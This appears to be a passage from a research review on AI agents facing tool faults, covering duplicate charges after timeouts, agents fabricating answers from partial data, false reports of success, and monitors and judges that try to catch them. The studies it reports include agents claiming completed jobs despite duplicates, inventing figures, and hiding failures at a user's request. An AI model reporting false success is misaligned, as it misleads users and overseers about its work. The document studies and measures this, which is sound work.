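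### Waiting before the check

Li also tested a harness that assumes a limit on how long requests stay in flight. When the model tries to resend a write, the harness waits until that limit plus the documented lag has passed since the original request. It then checks for the original write's effect and resends only if it finds none.

One test used a fixed delay of 90 seconds. Another drew delays between 40 seconds and two hours on a logarithmic scale, so a delay of one to two hours was as likely as one of 40 to 80 seconds. Engineers call such a distribution heavy-tailed when very long delays are fairly common. The results for late commits were:

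| Remedy | Exactly-once success, 90-second delay | Exactly-once success, varying delay | Average time per run, varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Assume a limit of 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Assume 2 minutes | 99% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Assume 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Assume 15 minutes | Not tested | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| Assume 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
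| Keys on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write, with the guard | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

With the fixed delay, a two-minute limit worked better than keys did in practice, so waiting is a good remedy if a service documents a short limit and keeps to it.

With varying delays, the chance that a request finishes within Δ seconds is

P(δ ≤ Δ) = ln(Δ/40) ÷ ln(7,200/40)

Waiting an hour covers 87% of delays by this formula, and it covered 82% of those in Li's sample. Covering 99% would take about an hour and 54 minutes. Few users would accept that wait for a $40 charge, though it might be reasonable for a monthly billing run.

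Some systems already rely on an assumed limit on how long data can spend travelling through the network. In *MSL 120sec still a good value?* (2022), a message to the group that maintains the internet protocol TCP, an engineer notes that the standard sets the maximum lifetime of a packet at 120 seconds. A computer waits twice that long after closing a connection. This limit does not cover a charge waiting in a server's queue.

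Frequent checks can also overload the system being checked. On April 12, 2025, banks sent India's payment network, UPI, too many requests for the status of earlier payments. According to India TV (2025), some banks kept sending these requests without waiting for answers, and the share of payments that succeeded fell to about 50% for two hours.

IANS's *NPCI directs banks to limit ‘check transaction’ API usage* describes the limits that the network's operator then set. Banks had to wait 90 seconds before the first check and could make at most three checks, preferably within two hours. If a check in those two hours found no transaction, the bank had to consult the settlement files once the settlement cycle was complete. An agent could likewise resolve an unclear result by consulting a slower, more authoritative record.

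### Keys on every write

Li tested the contract itself by making every write that was unsafe to repeat accept a key. The tool descriptions explained the new option, and nothing else changed. Agents attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. They fell from 61% to 9% on late commits and from 74% to 7% on redelivery.

The remaining failures came from how agents used the keys. In runs with late commits, agents retried writes with their original keys 432 times, and none of these retries created a duplicate. In 56 other cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those led to a duplicate. In two cases, the agent made a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both led to a duplicate.

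Adding the guard reduced redelivery duplicates to zero, but 7% of late commits still produced a duplicate. The guard was supposed to attach any missing keys. Duplicates probably remained because it accepted any key the model supplied on the retry, even if it differed from the key on the first attempt. Li recommends that the harness assign one fixed key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies.

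GPT-5.6 Sol did better still, creating no duplicates in any of the four harnesses when keys were available, even without the guard. Without keys, its duplicate rate was 35–37%. This is strong evidence that changing the contract works across harnesses, though this part of the study used only one model.

### Instructions and final reports

Every job in the main experiment included a sentence instructing the agent to do each action exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six models, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a read-back can resolve, and from 58% to 71% on late commits. The duplicate rate on redelivery barely changed, from 74% to 75%.

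The weaker models depended most on the instruction. Without it, their duplicate rate on faults that a read-back can resolve rose from 29% to 51%, while the frontier models' rate rose from 4% to 7%. Users rarely include such an instruction in everyday requests, so duplicates may be more common in ordinary use than in the main experiment.

Accurate tool descriptions also help. When Li removed every statement about how far queries lag, the duplicate rate rose from 22% to 34% in matched runs. Adding a warning that a write was not idempotent did not help; the rate was 24%.

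Agents were no more careful with actions they couldn't undo. After an unclear result, they repeated an irreversible write without checking in 9.6% of runs and a reversible one in 6.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The agent reported the job as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate, so users would seldom learn of one from the agent. This is understandable after redelivery, because the agent saw only a success. But after a timeout, it could have listed the write as uncertain.

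### What data from real services could settle

LIMBO gives each type of fault a similar number of runs, but in real services some faults are more common than others. Overall figures such as 72% success therefore do not predict how often an agent would fail in real use, which depends on how often requests commit late.

Consider only timed-out writes that have taken effect or will do so later, and let b be the share that commit late. Using Li's rates for frontier models, the share that end in a duplicate is

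0.56b + 0.005(1 − b)

| Share that commit late (b) | Share that end in a duplicate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 28% |

Once late commits make up about 1% of these timeouts, they cause more duplicates than lost replies do. So even rare late commits could be the main source of double charges by capable models.

Li chose the delay range of 40 seconds to two hours and did not measure it on real services. The proof does not depend on that range, but the success rates for waiting do. If almost every real request finished within two minutes, a harness could wait and then check with little delay.

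Delays can far exceed what engineers expect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an October 2025 outage that began with a late update to the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. One program checked that its update was newer than the one in use, but was then delayed for an unusually long time. Meanwhile, another program applied a newer update. The first program then overwrote that update with its older one, which a clean-up process deleted, leaving the service without an address in the affected region. Customers could not make new connections for almost three hours.

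The case shows that a check can be out of date by the time a delayed action takes effect, although it involved no agent and no duplicated action. To guarantee that requests are rejected after 90 seconds, a service would need to enforce the limit when it makes the change, because a check at the start of processing could be out of date by then.

The study has other limits. Its agents worked on only 12 kinds of job, so a few unusual jobs could have a large effect on the results. Li reached every model through one gateway and used the default settings. Li registered the main hypotheses in advance but later added the tests of waiting, the tests of keys on every write and the removal of the "exactly once" instruction. Li also decided later to separate the faults that a read-back can resolve from those it cannot. The original analysis combined the two groups and attributed 36% of the explained variance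 to the contract, 56% to the type of fault and 9% to the language model. Separating them makes sense because they need different remedies, but another study should test the division on new data.

Companies could fill the largest gap from their own logs. For each request that timed out, they could record whether it took effect, how long that took and when the effect became visible to a query. If the longest delays are short, waiting before checking is a reasonable safeguard for services that don't accept idempotency keys. If even 1% of requests take an hour, those services need keys or a firm limit on how late a request can take effect.

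## Does false success come from the model or from what the tool returns?

When the network delivers a charge request twice, the tool returns an ordinary success, so an agent that reports the job as done is repeating the tool's result. An agent can also receive a clear error and still claim success. Better models are the remedy if most false successes follow clear errors, but the tools and the checks around them have to change if misleading replies cause most of them.

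Most experiments on this question use tasks that end in an answer, such as a revenue total, rather than a side effect, such as charging a customer. In these tasks, false success means the agent presents a wrong or unsupported answer. Researchers often call this fabrication, although the agent may have reasoned correctly from incomplete data.

### Real files and databases, with planned faults

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built a testbed called RetryRealistic for *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. Its agents have eight tools for working with real files and databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. The 30 tasks each need a minimum of two to seven tool calls, depending on the task. Each has a known correct answer and another way to reach it if a tool fails.

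In each test, one chosen tool call goes wrong the first time the agent makes it. Three of the nine fault types are temporary, and a retry succeeds half the time. The other six persist, including partial data, in which the tool reports success but leaves out rows or, in some web replies, changes the numbers.

Four models attempted each task three times with every fault that applied to it, for a total of 2,100 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared each final answer with the correct one:

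| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

"Honest failure" is a generous label here, because it includes runs that ended without any answer.

The choice of model affects how often agents report false success. Claude Haiku was correct almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, so a model that completes tasks well may still misreport the ones it fails.

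The type of fault matters too:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission refused | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Script error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| File or record not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
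| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial data was the fault in 15% of the runs but accounts for about a third of the fabrications. The overall fabrication rate of 38.3% may be too low, because in 101 of the 324 runs the fault either never occurred or changed nothing. If all the fabrications came from the other 223 runs, the rate there would be 56%.

Agents honestly reported failure most often when they were refused permission, but mainly because they rarely found another way to the answer. They fabricated answers about as often as they did after a timeout.

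Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the model. They calculate that the fault explains 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model 3.8%. These figures only weakly support a general claim, because about 90% of the variation comes from neither factor alone, and a different choice of models or faults could reverse the order.

### Silent ingestion

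In one run, an agent had to report a company's total revenue. The tool returned only half of the rows and gave no error. The agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", which was the correct sum of the rows it received, but the true total was $48,750.

In what Kaynar and colleagues call silent ingestion, the agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees them and builds its answer on them. It doesn't retry or mention a problem, so anyone who reads only the answer has no reason to doubt it.

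A rival explanation is that agents fabricate after too many retries. Repeated errors fill the context, as in Yang's account of context contamination, and the agent eventually makes something up. To test this, the researchers counted how often agents retried a call that had visibly failed, using only the persistent faults:

| Retries of the same failing call | Runs | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
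|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1,322 | 20.7% | 34.3% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 84 | 11.9% | 69.0% | 19.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 7.0% | 82.2% | 10.9% |

About 93% of the fabrications in this table came after at most one retry, so long chains of retries can't have caused most of them.

The table reports a correlation, so it does not show that retrying makes agents honest. Partial data arrive with a success message, so an agent that receives them sees no failure to retry. Those runs mostly fall in the top row and are also the most likely to end in fabrication. An agent that keeps retrying may also use up its 20 steps and give no answer, which counts as an honest failure.

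Comparing runs with similar faults removes part of this problem. When a tool refused permission or required a login, agents fabricated in 11–15% of runs, no matter how often they retried.

For partial and malformed data, Kaynar and colleagues also counted how often agents repeated the faulty call. Agents repeated it at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call helps. It probably would not have helped much, because the tool was set to return faulty data again. An agent that suspected missing rows would have done better to count the rows in the database.

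### Changing only the reply

A separate experiment tested cause and effect more directly. Kaynar and colleagues kept the task, the faulty tool and the timing of the fault the same and changed only the payload, meaning the content of the tool's reply. Four models did 27 tasks three times with each payload:

| Payload | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
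| Valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| Statement that the data are unavailable | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

This is good evidence that misleading replies cause fabrication. When the reply was clear, the rate of correct answers rose by 18.5 points, while the rate of honest failure barely changed. A clear refusal therefore seems to have helped mainly by prompting agents to look for the data elsewhere.

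The effect of the tool's reply differed greatly between models. DeepSeek, the strongest model, fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a refusal, so its fabrications depended entirely on the reply. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest, fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% with a refusal. A clearer reply hardly helped it, so the main problem was the model itself.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found a similar pattern with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked it 688 questions that it could answer only with a tool, such as the balance of a particular account, and made every tool reply unusable. They counted a response as dishonest if it asserted a value the reply did not support or gave a false reason for refusing. With a typical prompt telling the model to base its answer on the tool's result, the rates were:

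| Tool's reply | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Success, with the value redacted | 45.3% |
| Success, with a corrupted value | 23.3% |
| Success, with outdated information | 18.6% |
| Success, but without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| Success, but empty | 8.1% |
| Success, but cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Server error or timeout | 0.0% |

The 3.5% for truncated data seems to contradict the 38.3% in RetryRealistic. The 3.5% is probably lower because Gemini could see that the requested value was missing. Half a revenue table still adds up to a plausible total, so nothing looks missing.

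Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9% by requiring the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. Telling the model to verify the reply lowered the rate only to 6.5%. The status line seems to work because it gives the model an accepted alternative to answering. It probably wouldn't have prevented the $32,000 answer, because an agent that hasn't noticed the missing rows would write "OK".

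### Incomplete replies from real tools

Commercial services also return misleading successes. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, describe a search service for finding people by job and company size. The service expects the code "vp" for a vice president and "51,200" for a company with 51 to 200 employees. All four of these requests returned a success code:

| Job filter | Company size filter | Results |
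|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | None | 160,884 |

The service treated an unfamiliar job title as one that nobody held. It ignored the size filter that contained a hyphen and returned people from companies of every size. An agent could easily report either result as fact.

Li and colleagues sent 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors. All 111 requests that broke a rule stated in the tool's schema, its machine-readable description, produced a clear error. Of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in text for human readers, 44 failed silently.

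The researchers then gave twelve models ordinary search tasks. One filter accepted at least 17 department names, but its description gave only one example. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a name the service did not recognise. When the researchers listed the accepted names in the schema, this happened in none of 89 attempts. A better model would not have solved this, because the models had no way to know the names.

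These failures also led to false reports. In 41% of the 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. Agents tried another name in 11 runs, but none found the right one. The authors are affiliated with Monid, whose platform they used to reach the services, but they published a record of every call so others can check the results.

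Data can also disappear between the tool and the model, so an answer could be wrong even if both work perfectly. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examines a harness that shortened any tool result longer than 6,000 characters. Over 720 runs, it shortened 3,827 of 11,189 results. In those shortened results, one field reached the model in 4.7% of calls, while another reached it in 99.3%.

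The model can lose data too. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) examines an agent that answers questions about flights. The agent never invented a whole table when the data had reached it. But when a user asked for a list of flights, it printed only 55 of the 74. When the user then asked for the afternoon flights, the agent worked from its shortened list and returned 45, although there were only 11.

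### Written reasoning and honesty instructions

Kaynar and colleagues reran their tests without chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. The share of correct answers did not change, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. With partial data, it rose from 38% to 52%. Writing out its reasoning may help an agent notice that a result looks incomplete.

Kraishan (2026) reports evidence to the contrary in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the experiment mentioned earlier in which agents flagged explicit errors far more often than plausible wrong values. The three reasoning models flagged faults 9.3 points less often than ordinary models from the same families, although they changed their next action more often. Kaynar's test is the better guide to the effect of reasoning because it used the same models with and without it. Kraishan's models differed in training, and an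 agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it counted as having missed it.

Kaynar and colleagues also told agents to report when data were unavailable and never to invent a value. This reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%, with almost no loss of correct answers. The instruction worked best when the tool returned a clear error. After refused permission, for example, fabrication fell from 15% to 6%. With partial data, fabrication was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it, because the instruction could not help an agent that treated its data as complete.

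Asking agents to check their data does not necessarily help either. Kraishan told two models to check briefly whether each tool result was what they expected. The models noticed 59.6% of plausible wrong values with this instruction and 60.6% without it.

Instructions about failure can also make an agent give up too soon. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) sent agents a message listing their unfinished steps and telling them to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 57.4% of runs with this message and 65.7% with a neutral reminder. In all 20 runs where only the neutral reminder led to success, a service had imposed a rate limit of one or five seconds, and the agent given the other message reported failure when it could have waited.

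A user's request can lead a model to claim success falsely even when the tool's error is clear. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed models a failed tool call and a user's request, then examined the reply. Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed success in 34% of responses and GPT-5.6 Terra in 25%. These claims were concentrated in replies to requests that forced a choice between given answers or asked the model to hide the failure, and neutral requests produced almost none.

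Across six models, telling the model to disclose failures reduced false success from 22.8% to 9.3%. Requiring the same models to report status, evidence, limitations and next action in separate fields reduced it to 0.8%. These errors came from the models, since they had all the information they needed to answer honestly.

### A monitor with four checks

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor for the agent. Once an error appears, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step and can suggest a correction. Before the agent submits its final answer, the monitor can apply four checks. Three are ordinary code, because an early version that asked a model whether the answer was fabricated rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

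The table applies the checks to the $32,000 answer:

| Check | How it works | Result for the $32,000 answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs | No objection, because the total matches the retrieved rows |
| Surface | If the answer contains no value to check, code asks the agent to restate it | Not needed |
| Recompute | Code recalculates sums, averages and counts from the retrieved rows | Passes, because the rows add up to $32,000 |
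| Drift | A model judges whether the answer addresses a different question | Passes, because the question is the right one |

The recompute check runs before the grounding check can reject an answer. Otherwise, the monitor might reject a correct total just because the agent calculated it and no tool returned it. If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer once.

Across all faults, the monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the drift check, fabrication was 13.4% and correct answers were 54.7%. The two Llama models gained most, with correct answers rising by about 20 percentage points for each. Claude Haiku fabricated less but also gave fewer correct answers. Some of the gain may come from the stronger model's advice during the run rather than from the final checks.

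On partial data, the monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the rate was 40.7% without the drift check. In 224 of 324 runs, the monitor never acted because no error had appeared. When it did act, an answer based on incomplete rows could still pass every check (see the table). Partial data therefore caused almost half of the remaining fabrications.

Panthi and Abdelfattah avoid the first of these problems by checking every tool result, whether or not there was an error. Their software learns rules from successful runs, such as that a price is always positive or that a start date comes before an end date. If a result breaks a rule, the software warns the agent and lists other tools it could use. In tests with faults that gave no error, this raised task completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. Removing the list of tools eliminated the gain, so agents needed the alternatives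 as well as the warning.

Such rules can detect only the kinds of fault they cover. When Panthi and Abdelfattah used faults modelled on real incidents, the software detected 46% of those outside its rules, and completion did not improve. The software could also fail to detect that half of a revenue table is missing, since every row that remains may be valid.

A more direct remedy is for the tool to report how much it left out. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) points out that many tools return only the first page of a result without indicating that there are more rows. If a tool returns n rows and also reports that N rows matched the request, the harness can reject any total unless n = N. In the revenue example, the harness would find that n was half of N and fetch the other rows before the agent added anything up.

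### When the model trusts its own memory

A model can also receive a correct reply and fail to use it. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, tested whether models follow a tool's reply when it conflicts with what they probably remember, such as a stock price different from the one a model would guess. The benchmark has 750 questions of this kind in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, and another 250 that need no tool.

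Soni tested 19 models. These six show the range of results on the 750 questions:

| Model | Used the reply correctly | Never called the tool | Ignored the reply | Added invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% |
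| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% |

Apart from the two Llama models, no model ignored the tool's reply on more than 5.5% of questions. Failing to call the tool was a much more common error. One small model outside the main comparison, glm-4-9b, never made a valid tool call but sometimes wrote as if it had, naming the tool and giving a plausible value. That false success can't have come from the tool, because the tool never ran.

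The subject also mattered, with the median model ignoring the reply on 12.2% of finance questions but only 0.7% of cybersecurity questions. These figures exclude the two Llama models and use a stricter automatic scoring method. The finance rate may be higher because models have stronger memories of share prices, which conflict with the tool's answer, though Soni could not test this directly.

Size alone does not explain the differences between models. Llama-3.1-70B called a tool on 78% of the questions that needed none, while Qwen2.5-72B, a model of similar size, never did. This suggests that training has a large effect on how a model uses tools and supports the view that better models can reduce some false successes.

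But a model that scores high on ToolFailBench can still be prone to silent ingestion, because the benchmark gives credit for trusting the tool. A model that accepted every reply would do well on these questions and would also report $32,000 as the company's revenue. A reliable agent has to prefer the tool's data to its own memory and still notice when those data are incomplete.

### What current frontier models might do

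Kaynar and colleagues did not test a leading frontier model as an agent. Newer results suggest that current leading models would do much better on the same test after clear errors. In one of Gupta's experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every recoverable case with an available result, without special advice. They would probably fabricate very little after a timeout or a refused permission, at least if the user did not pressure them.

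The improvement with misleading data would probably be smaller. The ToolMaze tests in *When Tools Fail* included two strong models from earlier in 2026. The table shows how often they completed tasks when a fault affected only the first call to a tool:

| Model and prompt | No fault | Clear error | Plausible but wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard prompt | 77.0% | 49.0% | 5.8% |
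| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned about faulty tools | Not applicable | 75.5% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard prompt | 71.3% | 59.8% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned about faulty tools | Not applicable | 65.3% | 43.3% |

The warning helped these models much more than Kraishan's instruction helped the smaller ones, perhaps because it also explained how to recover. Many of ToolMaze's wrong results also contain a visible clue, such as a negative stock count, that a strong model can use if it expects faults.

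A tool may return half a revenue table that looks exactly like a complete one. No model can then detect the missing rows by reasoning about the reply, just as no model can tell from a timeout whether a charge went through. A better model could still count the rows with a separate query, but it would have to do so routinely, even when nothing seemed wrong.

A useful rerun would therefore test each task with three versions of the reply: a complete table, a shortened table that states how many rows are missing, and a shortened table that does not indicate that any are missing. It should also record whether the agent checks the result independently. If current models handle the second version well but still report $32,000 in the third, the remaining errors come from the tool, and the most reliable fix is for the tool to report the number of missing rows.

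## Can another model or a simple classifier spot false success?

A developer who can't change the model or its tools can still check the agent's final report independently. The usual choice is a judge, a second language model that reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent completed the task. Some researchers prefer a text classifier, which looks for words that tend to accompany false success. Others read the agent's internal activity or query the system the agent claims to have changed.

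### Advani's two sets of runs

Laksh Advani compared judges with classifiers in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a June 2026 study. The study's first dataset contains 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, the successor to the customer service benchmark that Cao and colleagues examined. Agents from eight model families served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The benchmark graded each run by the final state of the database, and 1,730 runs failed.

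Advani labelled the failed runs by searching the agent's last message for set phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" counted as an admission of failure. A message with only claims made the run a false success, and a message with only admissions made it an honest failure. The rest were ambiguous. A manual check of 200 runs agreed with these labels 91.5% of the time. The last three columns are shares of the failed runs:

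| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen's written reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

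The second set comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, shopping, payment and music apps. Agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so the labels do not depend on wording. Advani excluded two agent designs that always recorded "success", as well as runs that recorded nothing. In the remaining 1,879 failed runs, the agent claimed success 1,425 times (75.8%). The agents used old models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so this rate is a poor estimate for current models.

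### Comparing judges with classifiers

Advani measured each detector by its AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random false success as more suspicious than a random true success. If s_F and s_T are the two scores, then

AUROC = P(s_F > s_T) + ½ P(s_F = s_T)

Suppose a detector scores five reports that a $40 charge went through. The two false reports score 0.9 and 0.4, and the three true ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a false report with a true one, and the false report scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

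Five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, read about 300 of the customer service runs under five prompts. The highest score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the agent's closing message. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification with the expected actions. Similarly, *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging tool calls, agreed less with a program's grades when they could see the correct answer.

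The classifiers count words and pairs of words and give more weight to those that appear in few runs. The main one scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. It took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge. In the AppWorld test, where the detectors were given only a list of the agent's calls, the best judge scored 0.54 and the classifier 0.95.

Advani's explanation is that judges treat confident closing language as evidence of success. Three judges rated each run's likelihood of failure from 0 to 1, and their ratings were 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs that ended with a claim of success than for runs that ended with an admission of failure. Some of this gap is reasonable, because an agent's admission is good evidence of failure. A small experiment better isolated the effect of wording by having GPT-4o rewrite the last messages of runs in which the agent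 had admitted failure. The new messages claimed success, but the agents' actions were unchanged. Two judges each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 runs, so confident wording can mislead a judge, though in this test it usually did not.

In AppWorld, Advani argues, the judges mistook long sequences of actions for signs of success.

### Problems with the comparison

The AppWorld scores do not show whether a detector can tell false successes from true ones. The test compared false successes with failures that the agents admitted, so every run in it had failed. A perfect judge would label every run a failure and score 0.5, so the 0.54 is no evidence against judges. The classifier's 0.95 shows that it can distinguish agents that claim success from agents that admit failure, but the status field already contains that information. A better test would have compared the false successes with the 589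 runs in which, by the study's own counts, the same agents claimed success and had succeeded.

The customer service test addresses the right question, but its labels favour the classifier. Advani used confident phrases to select the false successes, so all of them contain such phrases, while the true successes include messages with and without them. This raises the score of a classifier that learns the phrases and lowers the score of a judge that trusts them. The classifier's most useful features were "has been" and "successfully".

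Advani ran two checks that make this less worrying. Removing the classifier's 30 most useful words and phrases barely changed its score, and a version that ignored the closing message did almost as well. A stricter test would compare false successes only with true successes that contain the same confident phrases.

The comparison between the classifier and the best judge also needs correcting. When each flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the judge caught 13%. But the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's runs and about 45% of the judge's. At a 45% share, even a perfect judge would catch only 22% of them by flagging a tenth of the runs. Adjusted to a 7% share, the judge would catch about 16%, so the classifier keeps most of its lead. The adjustment matters more for false alarms, because it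 lowers the share of the judge's alarms that are correct from the reported 58% to about 11%, compared with 50% for the classifier.

### What the classifier learns

The classifier's score depends on how closely new runs resemble its training data. These are the results for its simplest version, which adds up a weight for each word or pair of words:

| Test runs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random runs left out of training | 0.91 |
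| Runs by a new model | 0.90 |
| New tasks | 0.85 |
| A new domain (airline to shop, or the reverse) | 0.69 |
| A new domain, with 50 local examples of each kind | 0.79 |
| A new domain, with 100 local examples of each kind | 0.83 |

Collecting local examples takes a lot of work. If 5% of runs are false successes, a company has to check about 2,000 runs against its records to find 100 of them. A company that can do this already has a reliable way to detect false success, so the classifier only helps with runs that are impractical to check this way.

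The customer's writing style can also affect a text detector's results. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a detector that measures how much a run's wording differs from that of successful runs. Its AUROC was 0.81 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.55 when a local open model did.

A change in the agent's style can also make the classifier miss false success. In Advani's rewriting experiment, the classifier gave only 10 of 50 rewritten runs a score above 0.5, although all 50 now falsely claimed success. The classifier never queries the state, so if two agents describe a $40 charge in the same words, they get the same score whether or not the customer paid.

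### How many alarms would be false

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when false success is rare. Let p be the share of reported successes that are false, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of true successes that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are false is

f(1 − p) ÷ [rp + f(1 − p)]

Advani's figures imply values of r and f for three thresholds. The table applies them to 1,000 reported successes, of which 50 (5%) are false:

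| Threshold | False successes caught | False successes missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (r = 51%, f = 1.5%) | 26 | 24 | 14 | 36% |
| Middle (r = 72%, f = 5.4%) | 36 | 14 | 51 | 59% |
| Loose (r = 89%, f = 15%) | 45 | 5 | 141 | 76% |

If only 10 of the 1,000 reports were false, the middle threshold would catch seven of them and raise 53 false alarms.

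An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of failure. For the $40 charge, the harness can investigate by querying the billing service. If that query takes few resources, the harness should run it for all 1,000 reports, and the classifier is unnecessary. The classifier is more useful when a person has to check the reports. At the middle threshold, a reviewer would read 87 runs instead of 1,000 and find 36 of the 50 false successes.

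### Why telecom agents rarely claimed false success

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also use tools to inspect and change the phone, an arrangement called dual control. If the agent wrongly says mobile data is working again, the customer can check and object. Advani suggests this independent check may explain why only 15 of 442 telecom failures were false successes.

The domains differ in other ways, however. Telecom tasks involve troubleshooting, while many of the phrases used for labelling concern refunds, bookings and orders, so the labelling could miss a false claim such as "your data should work now".

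The agents also failed in different ways. Naagarajan and Streif replayed GPT-4.1's failed τ²-bench runs to see whether the agent had made the goal impossible to reach. It had done so in 87% of telecom failures and 63% of shop failures.

Advani therefore presents the explanation as a hypothesis. One test would be to run the same telecom tasks with customers who can see the phone's state and with customers who can't. Even if the hypothesis is right, it applies only when the customer looks. For example, someone charged $40 twice may not notice until the card statement arrives.

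### Newer judges

Judges do better when the record shows the result of the work. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected 931 runs by agents that operate phones and had people label each one. A simple judge that used Gemini 3 Flash and up to 48 screenshots agreed with the labels 90.9% of the time. It still agreed 85.5% of the time with only the last screenshot, probably because a phone's screen often shows whether the action worked.

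A judge can also do well if it checks each claim in a report against the record, as FaithDetector does using GPT-6 Astra. Advani's judges were much older models and gave one verdict on the whole task, so their low scores do not show how well current models can do.

The judge's instructions matter as well. *trajectory-judge* (Hadi Mohammadi, 2026) tested a judge built on a 14-billion-parameter model, using correct runs of a simulated support desk and versions of those runs with a single fault inserted. The judge first saw only the request and the final reply. For each of four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so these rates don't show that it detected the faults.

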